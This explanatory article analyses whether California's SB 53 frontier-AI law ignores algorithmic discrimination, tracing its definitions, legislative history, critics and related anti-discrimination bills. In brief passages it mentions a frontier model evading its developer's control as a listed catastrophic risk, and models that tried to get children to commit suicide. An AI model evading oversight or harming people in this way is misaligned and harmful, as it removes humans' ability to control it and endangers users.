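# The criticism that California's SB 53 ignores present AI harms such as bias and discrimination

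## The criticism and who has made it

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, requires the companies that build the most powerful AI models to disclose how they manage the risk of a catastrophe. Critics of laws like this one object that legislators are guarding against disasters that may never happen, while people already lose out on jobs, homes and loans because AI systems discriminate by race, age or sex.

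That objection contains three claims that people often treat as one. The first is that SB 53 does not deal with discrimination, which anyone can check by reading the statute. The second is that it should have, or that legislators should have dealt with discrimination instead. That depends on a judgement about what a single law ought to do. The third, the crowding-out claim, is that attention to catastrophe takes attention or action away from harms that already exist, so that passing SB 53 made protection against discrimination less likely. This is a causal claim, and it needs evidence about what legislators did and what they would otherwise have done. A person can accept the first claim and still think that SB 53 is a good law and did no damage to any other.

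### SB 53 and algorithmic discrimination

State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote SB 53, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. The law took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a legislative staff analysis for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, sets out those duties. The larger developers must publish a document explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, which are roughly risks of mass casualties or of a billion dollars in damage from a single incident. They must also summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new frontier model. Every frontier developer must report serious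 safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and may not punish safety staff who report dangers. A violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million. The companies choose their own safety measures but must follow the ones they describe.

The critics are concerned with a different kind of harm, algorithmic discrimination, which occurs when an automated system treats people in a legally protected group worse, or produces worse results for them, without justification. Suppose an employer trains screening software on the records of everyone it hired over twenty years, most of them under forty. The software finds what those records have in common, perhaps a recent graduation date, and scores new applicants on it. Older applicants then get low scores, though nobody entered anyone's age and no manager meant to exclude them. According to Alberto Rocha,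 who leads policy development at the Algorithmic Consistency Initiative, plaintiffs in lawsuits from 2025 and early 2026 make similar allegations, accusing hiring platforms of producing opaque scores that shut out older workers or perpetuate racial bias. Employers, landlords and banks use this kind of software, which can be small and cheap.

SB 53 was Wiener's second attempt at a law on frontier models. His earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to take safety measures as well as describe them. Developers would have had to assess before release whether a model could cause critical harm, withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk, hire outside auditors, and be able to shut a model down. On *Scaling Laws*, a podcast on AI and law, Wiener calls SB 1047 a liability law and SB 53 a transparency law (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025).

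Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, partly because it took no account of whether an AI system "involves critical decision-making or the use of sensitive data". This reason resembles the critics' complaint, since decisions about whom to hire or lend to would seem to fit that description. But he did not mention discrimination in the passages that the committee reprinted. He also made an objection the critics would not have shared, that the bill imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of large systems. In his view, it burdened harmless uses of large models while overlooking dangerous uses of small ones. Newsom convened a group of experts, and Wiener wrote some of its recommendations into SB 53, which again selects models by computing power rather than by how people use them.

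### What critics said about SB 1047

The best-known statements of the criticism date from 2024 and are about SB 1047, an earlier bill. They largely apply to SB 53 too, because the two bills cover much the same subject, but they aren't evidence of what the same people think of SB 53, which is much milder.

Alex Hanna came closest to saying that the state had picked the wrong problem. She was head of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, a nonprofit created by former members of Google's ethical AI team. She told CalMatters (2024), a newsroom that covers California politics, that with SB 1047, lawmakers were concentrating too much on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, and too little on specific forms of discrimination. She said she would rather have a ban on facial recognition in criminal investigations, where its use had already led to racial discrimination,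 and government standards for potentially discriminatory technology that contractors adopt. A legislature could in principle pass both as separate laws alongside a law on frontier models, so her argument is about where legislators spend their effort. It assumes that work on a frontier model law takes effort away from laws against discrimination.

Samantha Gordon did not appear to share that premise. She was chief program officer at TechEquity, a group that campaigns for economic justice in the technology sector and had lobbied for AB 2930, a bill against discriminatory automated decisions that its author withdrew that summer. Gordon saw "gaping holes" in California's AI rules without AB 2930, but she still called the passage of SB 1047 important progress. Veena Dubal, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, told CalMatters that the loss of AB 2930 reflected the power of technology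 companies in state politics. Her account offers an alternative to the crowding-out claim, since industry lobbying might have blocked AB 2930 even if Wiener had never written SB 1047.

In his 2024 essay *Why California’s AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who writes about AI policy, also wanted both kinds of law. He called SB 1047 too narrow because it concentrated on catastrophic harm, and his own list of AI's risks began with bias, but he still urged Newsom to sign it. He made predictions on both sides of the question of whether a law about catastrophes crowds out other AI laws. He feared that people would forget the other issues once the fight over SB 1047 ended, and he expected legislators to tell themselves that they had taken care of AI. But he also expected that a defeat would persuade everyone that the big technology companies always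 win, and that nobody would then bother to try again. By that reasoning, a law about catastrophes makes a law about discrimination more likely, because it proves that legislators can regulate the industry. Marcus gave no evidence for either prediction, though both could well be true of different legislators.

Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat in the US House of Representatives, made the same point when she wrote to Wiener in 2024 to oppose SB 1047. Marcus quotes her complaint that the bill favoured "hypothetical existential risks while largely ignoring demonstrable AI risks". She listed discrimination second among the demonstrable risks, after misinformation. The Nation (2024) quoted almost the same words from a letter by members of Congress, and printed the reply that the demonstrable risks need laws too and Congress could write some. Marcus reports Wiener's answer that SB 1047 was one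 piece of a puzzle and one of many AI bills then before the legislature.

The reply seems right on the point it addresses. Legislators usually fix an omission by amending the bill or passing a second one, and defeating SB 1047 would not by itself have helped a rejected job applicant. Lofgren's objection is a reason to vote no only if combined with an argument that the bill would make things worse for such people, and the quoted passage does not contain one.

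Evelina Ayrapetyan's *Time for California to Act on Algorithmic Discrimination* (2024) developed the contrast between hypothetical and known harms at greater length. Ayrapetyan, then a research fellow at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, published the article on 30 September 2024, the last day for Newsom to sign that year's bills. She argued that SB 1047 dealt with possible future events, such as AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure, while automated decision systems were already determining access to education, housing, credit and employment for millions of Americans. These systems often learn from biased or incomplete data, she wrote, and an algorithm that learned mainly from white patients may misdiagnose others. She wanted the law to require developers to disclose the data behind such systems. An earlier version of AB 2013, a bill on training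 data, would have done so, but legislators had narrowed it to generative AI, which produces text and images.

Ayrapetyan also complained that SB 1047 had taken most of the national publicity while other important AI bills went unnoticed, though she did not claim that it had drawn votes away from them. She gave different reasons for California's struggle to regulate automated decisions, writing that such systems are used in so many sectors that a law is hard to design, and that legislators lack the specialised knowledge.

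The people she cited for the view that SB 1047's dangers were speculative included Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford. Li later co-led the expert group that Newsom convened after the veto, so at least one prominent sceptic of SB 1047 contributed to the recommendations behind its successor.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection supported the critics' view of which harms had already occurred. As of September 2025, it counted bias, deepfakes and privacy violations among the risks with real-world effects, and described widespread harm from malicious users and loss of human control over AI as less established. Its staff also gave the argument for legislating anyway, taken from the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey by nearly 100 experts. Rules based on thin evidence may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence may leave society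 unprepared if AI capabilities jump suddenly. Someone who accepts that argument has a reason to support a law on catastrophic risk even if they agree with Ayrapetyan about which harms are better documented.

### The record on SB 53 itself

Rocha came closest to a recent version of the criticism in a 2026 commentary for CalMatters, which attacked California's AI laws as a group and did not name SB 53. He wrote that legislators had handled more than 30 AI-related bills in two years, and that the surviving ones relied almost entirely on training data summaries, incident reports and audits that arrive long after the damage. The incident reports that SB 53 requires fit that description. But Rocha objects to disclosure as a method. He wants technical constraints that prevent software from making discriminatory decisions, so he would presumably find a disclosure law about hiring software as inadequate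 as one about bioweapons. His main example of failure is Newsom's 2025 veto of SB 7, which would have required human review before an algorithm could fire or discipline a worker. He blames such failures on lobbying and the governor's worry about burdening innovation, not on the attention that catastrophic risk received.

Other critics of SB 53 have mostly objected that it does too little about catastrophe. The San Francisco Public Press's *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* described how late amendments had weakened the bill. Developers must report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, only if someone is hurt or killed as a result, and they may redact trade secrets from their safety plans without any official reviewing the redacted text. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, focused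 on the rules for employees who raise alarms. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) rated the law against ten principles on a four-level scale, and none of the ratings was higher than "partial". The main gaps it lists include the lack of mandatory audits, a dedicated regulator and rules on training data, but do not include discrimination.

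News coverage of the signing gives a similar impression. Lima-Strong (2025), in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*, gathered reactions the day after Newsom signed the bill. He found that SB 53 had broader support than SB 1047, including from consumer advocates, and the objections he reported came from industry.

Civil rights groups and institutes that study the social effects of technology would be expected to raise the discrimination criticism. Searches found no statements on SB 53 by ACLU California Action, the AI Now Institute or Data & Society. None of the three appears in the legislature's register of positions on the bill, and neither do Hanna's institute, the Greenlining Institute, Color of Change or the Electronic Frontier Foundation. Absence from the register means that a group recorded no position, not that it approved of the bill. It may have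 been busy with other bills, thought SB 53 harmless, or disliked it without saying so.

The committee printed that register for a hearing on 11 September 2025, the day before the Assembly passed the bill. It lists more than fifty names in support. Many are organisations that work on severe risks from advanced AI, but others include the California Federation of Labor Unions, the service workers' union SEIU California, the local campaign group Oakland Privacy, and TechEquity Action, the sister organisation of Gordon's TechEquity. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, where Ayrapetyan was a fellow when she wrote her article, also appears. People at the center had campaigned for rules on automated decisions, and the organisation saw no conflict in backing this law as well, though Ayrapetyan's own view of SB 53 cannot be inferred from its support.

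The nine listed opponents are all business groups. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association explained their objections in a joint letter. They opposed the revenue threshold because small companies can build dangerous models too. They also worried about exposing trade secrets and security details, and thought a $1 million fine was excessive for what might be a paperwork error. The passages the committee printed don't mention discrimination, although Lofgren had already shown opponents how to use it as an argument.

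Committee staff cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions, because the latest amendments had appeared only the week before. Changes since July had removed the requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Some listed supporters may therefore have endorsed a stronger bill than the one that became law. None of the changes the staff listed concerned discrimination.

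The committee had also heard the bill on 16 July 2025, two months before it passed. The transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025) shows the same line-up, with representatives of TechEquity Action and the labour federation speaking in support and only business groups speaking against. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who had written AB 2930, chaired the hearing and backed SB 53. Diane Dixon, the vice chair, asked Wiener whether his bill would take care of the other AI problems before the committee, such as chatbots "creating horrible things". Wiener replied that SB 53 was about very significant safety risks and that other bills might be about discrimination or deepfakes. Dixon asked whether that work would continue, and he said it would.

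## What the text of SB 53 covers and leaves out

Wiener described his own bill accurately when he told Dixon that other bills might deal with discrimination. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the enacted text, which does not contain the words "bias" or "discrimination". But a law can cover a harm without naming it, so the bill's definitions matter more than whether it uses those words.

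### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Most of the duties in SB 53 depend on its definition of "catastrophic risk", which specifies the size of the harm, the event that causes it, and what the AI model does in that event.

The size threshold requires a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Serious injuries count as well as deaths, though summaries sometimes give the threshold as 50 deaths, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection did in the opening of its September analysis. Property can be tangible or intangible, but a fall in a company's share value doesn't count.

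All of that harm must come from a single incident, a term the statute does not define. And in that incident the frontier model must do one of these things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
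- evade the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risks from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from a frontier model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

The definition leaves out much besides discrimination. At a hearing on 11 September 2025, which CalMatters transcribed, Dixon asked Wiener what the worst scenario was. Wiener described weapons and attacks on the banking system or the electric grid, then mentioned models that had tried to get children to commit suicide. He called that catastrophic for the family but said it "may or may not" fall within the bill's definitions. It very probably doesn't, because one child's death is far below the threshold. A developer must report a single death to the state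 only in narrow circumstances, such as when it has lost control of the model.

The thresholds for computing power and revenue narrow the law further. The 10^26 operations include any later training by the developer, and the $500 million includes affiliates' revenue. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to these thresholds every year, starting by January 2027. It is not assigned to review the definition of catastrophic risk, so legislators would have to amend the law themselves to cover discrimination.

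### A hiring tool that costs applicants $2 billion

Suppose a software company builds a hiring tool on a frontier model, and employers across the country use it. The tool wrongly rejects 100,000 applicants because of their age, and each loses $20,000 in wages. SB 53 would not treat this as a catastrophe, even though the losses total $2 billion, twice the statute's $1 billion threshold.

Nobody has died or suffered a serious injury, so the case depends on whether lost wages count as lost property. The statute doesn't mention wages. A lawyer for the applicants could point out that property includes intangible property, and that legislators excluded lost share value but not lost income. The developer's lawyer would answer that the applicants never had these jobs, so they lost money they hoped to earn, not something they owned. The developer seems to have the better argument, but the text doesn't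 settle the question.

The applicants would also have to show a single incident. Rejections by many employers over many months look like 100,000 separate decisions. Their lawyer might argue that the incident was the release of one faulty version of the tool, which led to the rejections. That argument would be more convincing if a single update had caused all the rejections within a week.

Even if the losses came to $2 trillion and a judge resolved every doubt about property and incidents in the applicants' favour, the answer would be the same, because the model has done none of the things on the list. It has not helped anyone make a weapon or carried out a cyberattack. Rejecting an applicant because of age may be illegal, but it isn't murder, assault, extortion or theft, even if no human looked at the decision. Nor has the model escaped anyone's control, since it is scoring applicants as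 the employers asked.

Suppose the model, acting without human oversight, had instead tricked the same people into paying $20,000 each for jobs that did not exist. That would be theft by false pretense, which the statute lists, and the money would clearly be lost property. The only open question would be whether the thefts were a single incident. The victims and the sum are the same in both cases, so the difference under SB 53 is what the model did.

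Even if a harm met the definition, employers would have no duties under SB 53. MultiState (2025), which follows state legislation, notes that the law regulates developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, not deployers, the businesses that use AI tools to deal with customers. The company that built the hiring tool would have no duties either, unless it had also trained a frontier model. The example also assumes that the tool runs on a frontier model. A tool that an employer trained on its own hiring records might use a tiny fraction of 10^26 operations, in which case SB 53 would not apply to anyone involved.

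### How the definition changed during 2025

The 8 July 2025 draft of the bill, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarised for its hearing that month, was broader in ways relevant to the example. Several parts of the definition later changed.

| Part of the definition | Draft of 8 July 2025 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 100 | More than 50 |
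| Financial harm above $1 billion | Damage to "rights in money or property" | Damage to, or loss of, property |
| Event | A single incident, scheme, or course of conduct | A single incident |
| Cyberattacks | The model conducts or assists in one | The model conducts one with no meaningful human oversight |
| Crimes | Extortion, theft, or a serious or violent felony, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, with no meaningful human oversight |

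The applicants would have had a better case under the draft on two points. Someone unlawfully deprived of a job offer may well have a legal claim to compensation, which is easier to call a right in money than property. The phrase "course of conduct" also fits a tool that makes the same mistake thousands of times over several months.

But the draft required the harm to involve a "dangerous capability", and its list of such capabilities was close to the final one: help with weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes and escape from control. The draft's category of serious or violent felonies was broader than the crimes in the enacted law, but hiring discrimination is normally a civil matter. Neither version therefore covers the hiring tool, so the later changes did not remove any protection from the applicants.

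The changes mainly affected harms already on the list. Under the draft, a model's small thefts from millions of accounts over a year could have counted as a single scheme, but under the enacted law a developer can argue that each theft was a separate incident. That part of the list also no longer covers a model that helps a human criminal carry out a cyberattack, because the model must now act without meaningful oversight.

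The new wording on property came with amendments that Wiener accepted at the July hearing. The committee's staff discussed the main amendments one by one but gave no reason for this change. The version of 5 September no longer contained the words "scheme, or course of conduct". Business groups had been asking for similar changes. In July, Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce told the committee that the definition of catastrophic risk should be "simplified and narrowed", according to the CalMatters transcript. In September, committee staff wrote that the bill had been narrowed to address opponents' concerns. Nothing in either analysis suggests that anyone had discrimination in mind when making these edits.

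### What developers must disclose

The disclosure duties do not undercut the critics' complaint, because they reach no further than the definition. For example, they do not require a general account of how a model behaves.

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" covering ten topics. The developer must describe how it uses national and international standards, how it decides that a model has become capable enough to be dangerous, what it does in response, and how it reviews those precautions before releasing the model. It must also describe its use of outside assessors, its cybersecurity, its incident response plans, its internal governance, how it handles risks from models it uses only internally, and when it will update the framework.

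Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. The report must give the developer's website and contact method, along with the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators, and other steps they took under the framework. They also send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

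None of these items requires a test for bias. The restrictions on use come closest, because a developer that forbids customers to reject job applicants without human review would have to publish that rule, but SB 53 does not require any developer to adopt one. The reference to national and international standards also does little to address bias. Even if a standard covers bias, a company could leave that part out of its framework, because the statute defines the framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risk.

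A developer may publish bias tests voluntarily. SB 53 encourages companies to go beyond the minimum and lets them include the required information in the longer documents that many already release with a new model. However, its ban on false or misleading statements covers only catastrophic risk and a large company's compliance with its own framework. A developer that exaggerated how fairly its model treats women would not break this law, although it might break another.

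The whistleblower protections have the same limit, covering only employees who are responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents and who report either a violation of the act or a danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. An employee who discovers that a model scores women's résumés lower would have to rely on California's older whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place and which protects employees who report violations of law.

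### Equitable computing and local rules

Some material around the bill does refer to fairness. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection counted bias among the risks with real-world effects and classed it as a malfunction, in the same category as loss of human control. Its staff also warned that when a few frontier models are used everywhere, a flaw or bias in one could cause failures across whole sectors, such as healthcare and finance. That warning is a good argument for testing frontier models for bias, but it appears only in the committee's background discussion and creates no duty.

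The statute comes closest to addressing bias and discrimination in its plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster. A 14-member consortium must design the cluster to promote AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable", and three of the seats are for stakeholder groups such as ethicists and consumer advocates. "Equitable" here appears to concern who can use computing power, because the statute requires the consortium to enable equitable innovation by giving more people access to it. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, told the committee that Stanford had about 300 of the specialised chips that AI requires, while Microsoft had 1.8 million.

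Bauer-Kahan said in September that AI posed many risks to equity and that competition was one of the best ways to combat them, so a public cluster would make AI "more equitable". University researchers may use CalCompute to study discrimination, or new companies may use it to build fairer tools. But Senator Scott Wiener's office presented the project as industrial policy, and the statute does not direct the cluster towards work on bias. This part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

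SB 53 overrides some local law, but it appears to leave local protections against discrimination in place. The override applies only to rules that a city or county adopted on or after 1 January 2025 and that specifically concern how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), which reproduces the official summaries of the bill's successive versions, confirms this wording. A city ordinance that required employers to audit their hiring software would survive because it would regulate different companies for a different purpose. An ordinance that required frontier developers themselves to test for racial bias would probably survive too, because racial bias is not a catastrophic risk under the statute. SB 53 also leaves duties and remedies under other laws intact, so a company cannot answer a discrimination claim by showing that it complied with SB 53.

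### Why the law is so narrow, and whether it had to be

Wiener's explanation, to Dixon and in his opening statement on 16 July, was that the legislature was dividing up the work and that the committee had already handled bills on algorithmic discrimination. Later in the hearing, he said legislators were also grappling with AI making profound decisions about people's employment and banking with no human involved.

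The governor's expert group advised policymakers to concentrate on marginal risk, meaning the danger that these models add to what society already accepts from older technology such as search engines. Committee staff used this test to defend the bill's list, arguing that designing a new pathogen or launching a large cyberattack once took an expert, and that a frontier model may put such things within reach of many more people. However real those dangers are, discrimination does look different by this standard, because employers could already discriminate with simple software or none at all.

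The marginal risk test does not clearly exclude bias. An applicant rejected by one employer's flawed hiring method may succeed at another employer that uses a different method, but if every employer uses tools built on the same frontier model, that applicant may be rejected everywhere. That would be a new risk, very close to the one the committee's staff described for healthcare and finance.

The practical case for separate laws is stronger. The expert group warned against relying on a single threshold for every purpose, because different AI systems present different risks. Computing power works reasonably well for identifying the few companies that train frontier models, but poorly for identifying hiring tools. Whether a hiring tool discriminates also depends on things the model's developer may never see, such as the employer's past records and the score an applicant needs to get an interview,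 so a law on hiring has to apply to employers.

Politics probably mattered as well. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's previous bill, and in July Assembly member Jacqui Irwin, who had not voted for that bill, urged Wiener to settle his differences with the opposition and make sure the governor could support this one. New duties on discrimination would have given opponents more to object to. This is an inference, and Wiener did not cite political opposition as a reason at either hearing.

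Critics can reasonably reply that SB 53 could have addressed bias without regulating employers. Legislators could have added one line to the transparency report requirements, making large developers summarise their tests of whether a model treats people differently by race, sex or age. For example, a developer could give its model thousands of pairs of résumés that differ only in the name and publish the difference in scores. Large developers already have to produce a report for each new model, so the extra cost would probably be small.

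This reply shows that leaving bias out was a choice, not a requirement of the law's design. It is less clear that the choice harmed the 100,000 applicants very much. A published bias test might have warned employers away from the model or given the applicants' lawyers useful evidence. But it would not have barred anyone from using the tool, and it would have missed any bias that the tool's builder or the employers introduced afterwards. It also would not have covered tools that don't use a frontier model.

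New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. In September 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compared SB 53 with the version of New York's RAISE Act that had passed that state's legislature. That version was stricter in some respects, allowing 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days and fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. But the committee found that the two bills defined the risks and incidents they covered in similar ways, so the higher fines would not have applied to discrimination in hiring.

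## What other laws do about AI discrimination in California

Wiener told colleagues in July 2025 that other bills dealt with discrimination. The main one was AB 1018, which would have regulated automated decision systems in fields such as hiring, housing and health care. It never became law, but California already prohibited employers from rejecting people because of their age, with or without software. AB 1018 and the bills before it would mostly have made such discrimination easier to detect, by requiring companies to test their systems and tell people when they had used one.

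### Laws and rules that already apply

California's Fair Employment and Housing Act, in its present form since 1980, bars employers with five or more workers from discriminating by race, sex, disability and other characteristics, including age for people over 40. It also covers most landlords. Plaintiffs don't always have to prove intent to discriminate. If a screening test rejects older applicants at a much higher rate than younger ones, the employer generally has to show that the test serves a real business need. The state's Civil Rights Department can investigate and sue, and people can bring their own lawsuits after filing a complaint with the department.

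Protection for borrowers is weaker. The Unruh Civil Rights Act bars businesses from discriminating against customers, but plaintiffs must usually prove intent, which is hard when a lending model has learned a bias that nobody intended.

The Civil Rights Council, which writes the department's regulations, has specified how the employment rules apply to software. LAist's *Three bills would protect California workers from AI management* reported in August 2025 that these regulations cover recruitment, hiring and promotion and would take effect that October. They forbid employers to use automated decision systems that discriminate, and require employers to keep the data from their automated decision systems for four years. The department and private plaintiffs enforce the regulations as they do the act itself. Employers do not have to test for bias, but they have good reason to, because a court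 may consider whether they tested, how well, and how they responded to the results.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's rules apply to larger businesses, and to those that handle a lot of personal data, when they use software to replace or nearly replace human judgement in decisions about jobs, housing, loans, education or health care. The business must tell people beforehand, explain on request how the system reached its decision, and let them opt out or, in many cases, appeal to a human reviewer. The rules took effect in January 2026, but businesses have until January 2027 to meet these duties. The agency and the state attorney general enforce the rules, and individuals cannot sue under them.

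The agency had planned stricter rules, but it voted in July 2025 to weaken its draft under pressure from legislators, business groups and Newsom, LAist reported. An employer whose managers properly review the software's scores before deciding may now fall outside the rules.

Newsom also signed AB 316 in 2025. Under this law, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *2025 Legislative Bill Summary* (2025), a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer defend itself against a civil claim by arguing that the system acted autonomously.

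### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known test of how existing discrimination laws apply to hiring software is a federal lawsuit against Workday, whose software employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used the software and was rejected every time. He said one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday in California for discrimination based on race, age and disability, under federal laws written long before AI was used to screen applicants.

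Workday argued that it was not the employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that the company could still be liable as the employers' agent if they had delegated the job of rejecting candidates to its software.

In May 2025 Lin let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. The group could be enormous, since Workday said that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the relevant period. Her order was preliminary, and more than two years after Mobley sued, the court had not yet decided whether the software discriminates.

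The 100,000 applicants in the earlier example would therefore have a claim under existing law, possibly against the toolmaker as well as the employers, but they would have difficulty finding out that they had been discriminated against. A rejection in the middle of the night made Mobley suspicious, but most applicants just get an email. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Assembly member behind the main anti-discrimination bills, gave this difficulty as her reason for wanting a new law. California has strong protections against discrimination, she said in a 2024 article republished by KQED, "but under these systems we need more information."

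### The bills, from 2023 to 2026

Bauer-Kahan first tried in 2023 with AB 331, which would have required companies that build or use automated decision tools to assess them for discrimination. The Assembly Appropriations Committee, which reviews the cost of bills, held the bill that May, and it went no further.

Bauer-Kahan's next attempt, AB 2930, came in 2024. According to KQED, it would have required developers to send impact assessments to the Civil Rights Department and made the use of discriminatory AI illegal in sectors including housing, finance, insurance and health care, with a fine of $25,000 per violation. The Senate Appropriations Committee narrowed the bill to employment, where California needed it least because the civil rights and privacy agencies were already drafting rules expected to address discrimination. Bauer-Kahan withdrew the bill and promised a stronger one.

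The Assembly passed AB 1018 by 50 votes to 16 in June 2025, and the bill cleared two Senate committees. On 12 September, Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan postponed the bill until the following year to allow more discussion with interested groups and the governor's office, according to her office's *1018 Legislative Update* (2025). She called this a pause and "not a retreat".

The bill returned in a much weaker form on 21 August 2026, ten days before the session ended. CalMatters' *AB 1018* reproduces the official summaries of each version, which show how much the bill had changed.

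| Part of AB 1018 | As introduced, February 2025 | Last version, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's main duty | Evaluate the system's performance and share the results | Give customers instructions for using the system |
| Outside audits | Required | Dropped |
| Right to opt out | Yes | Dropped |
| Disclosure to the person affected | After any consequential decision | Only if the decision went against them |
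| Right to appeal | Yes | Only if the decision went against them |

*Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026), from the Orange County Business Council, a business lobby group, called these cuts "meaningful improvements" but still objected to another set of compliance duties and the risk of lawsuits. By 30 August the bill was ready for a final vote in the Senate. FastDemocracy's *Automated decision systems*, a log of the bill's progress, records no such vote, and the session ended the next day. California bills do not carry over from one two-year session to the next, so supporters of AB 1018 would have to introduce a new bill in 2027. The last version would have given rejected applicants notice that software was involved and a way to appeal, but it would not have required anyone to test that software for bias.

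A narrower bill on the workplace, Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 7, reached the governor in 2025. The "No Robo Bosses Act" would have required employers to tell workers about automated decision systems and limited how employers used them. Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message, as quoted by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, he objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that would apply to "even the most innocuous tools", and to overly broad restrictions on employers. Mithani (2025), in *What Tech Bills California Governor Newsom Signed Or Vetoed in 2025*, adds that he did not want to legislate on matters that the privacy agency's forthcoming rules, which he had just helped to weaken, might address.

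McNerney tried again in 2026 with SB 947. At an April hearing, recorded in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement* (2026), Ashley Hoffman of the California Chamber of Commerce complained that the bill was broader than SB 7, which Newsom had vetoed. SB 947 applied whenever software assisted in a decision to discipline or fire someone, while SB 7 had applied to some decisions only when the employer relied primarily on the software. But she agreed that a human should be involved. Legislators later restored "primarily", and the final votes were 28 to 10 in the Senate and 53 to 14 in the Assembly, according to McNerney's office.

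Newsom signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). It takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026). *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) explains its main requirements. An employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire a worker, a ban that no other state has. If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a human must corroborate the result, and the employer must notify the worker and, if asked, describe the data it used. Employers also may not use these systems to predict which workers will exercise their legal rights and then act against them. State officials enforce the law.

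SB 947 will help some victims of discrimination, such as a warehouse worker whom software marks as slow because of a disability. But its bans and checks on discipline and dismissal protect people who already have a job, not the 100,000 applicants, who were never hired. The law also doesn't cover tenants or borrowers.

The bill closest to the critics' concern in 2026 was SB 503, which covers software that helps clinicians decide on diagnosis and treatment. It would require developers to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce foreseeable bias. Ayrapetyan described the danger of such bias when she wrote about misdiagnosed patients. The bill stalled in 2025, but the legislature passed it in 2026, and in mid-September it was awaiting Newsom's signature or veto.

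### Did SB 53 get in the way?

The timing of two other bills gives the criticism some support. Bauer-Kahan paused AB 1018 on 12 September 2025, the day the Assembly passed SB 53. Newsom vetoed SB 7 about two weeks after he signed SB 53. According to FastDemocracy, AB 1018 went to the inactive file, where bills wait without a vote, "at the request of Senator Wiener".

Wiener's request in the last entry is weak evidence that he opposed AB 1018. Bauer-Kahan had announced the pause the day before, and because she sat in the Assembly, she needed a senator to request it on the Senate floor. *AB 1018* (2025), from the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, shows that Wiener also voted for the bill in July, when the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 11 to 2. Bauer-Kahan, in turn, chaired the committee that passed SB 53 by 10 votes to 0, and AB 1018's two sponsors, SEIU California and TechEquity Action,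 both backed SB 53. She and the sponsors evidently did not think that SB 53 would keep a law against algorithmic discrimination from passing. They knew the legislature well, though they may have been wrong.

The longer history also counts against the crowding-out claim, because bills on AI discrimination were already failing before SB 53. AB 331 failed in 2023, before Wiener had introduced any bill on frontier models. AB 2930 failed in 2024, when SB 1047 did get most of the attention, but SB 1047 didn't become law either.

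Cost was one obstacle to AB 1018. Bills that would cost the state more than $50,000 go to a list called the suspense file, where the appropriations committees can stop them with little public debate. LAist reported that staff estimated AB 1018 could cost local agencies, state agencies and the courts hundreds of millions of dollars. Bauer-Kahan said she was surprised, because nearly 200 state agencies had reported that they used no high-risk automated systems. AB 1018 still got through the committee, but cost remained an obstacle for such bills the next year. In May 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee held SB 1248, on state agencies' use of automated decision systems, though an earlier committee had approved it 9 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1248* (2026).

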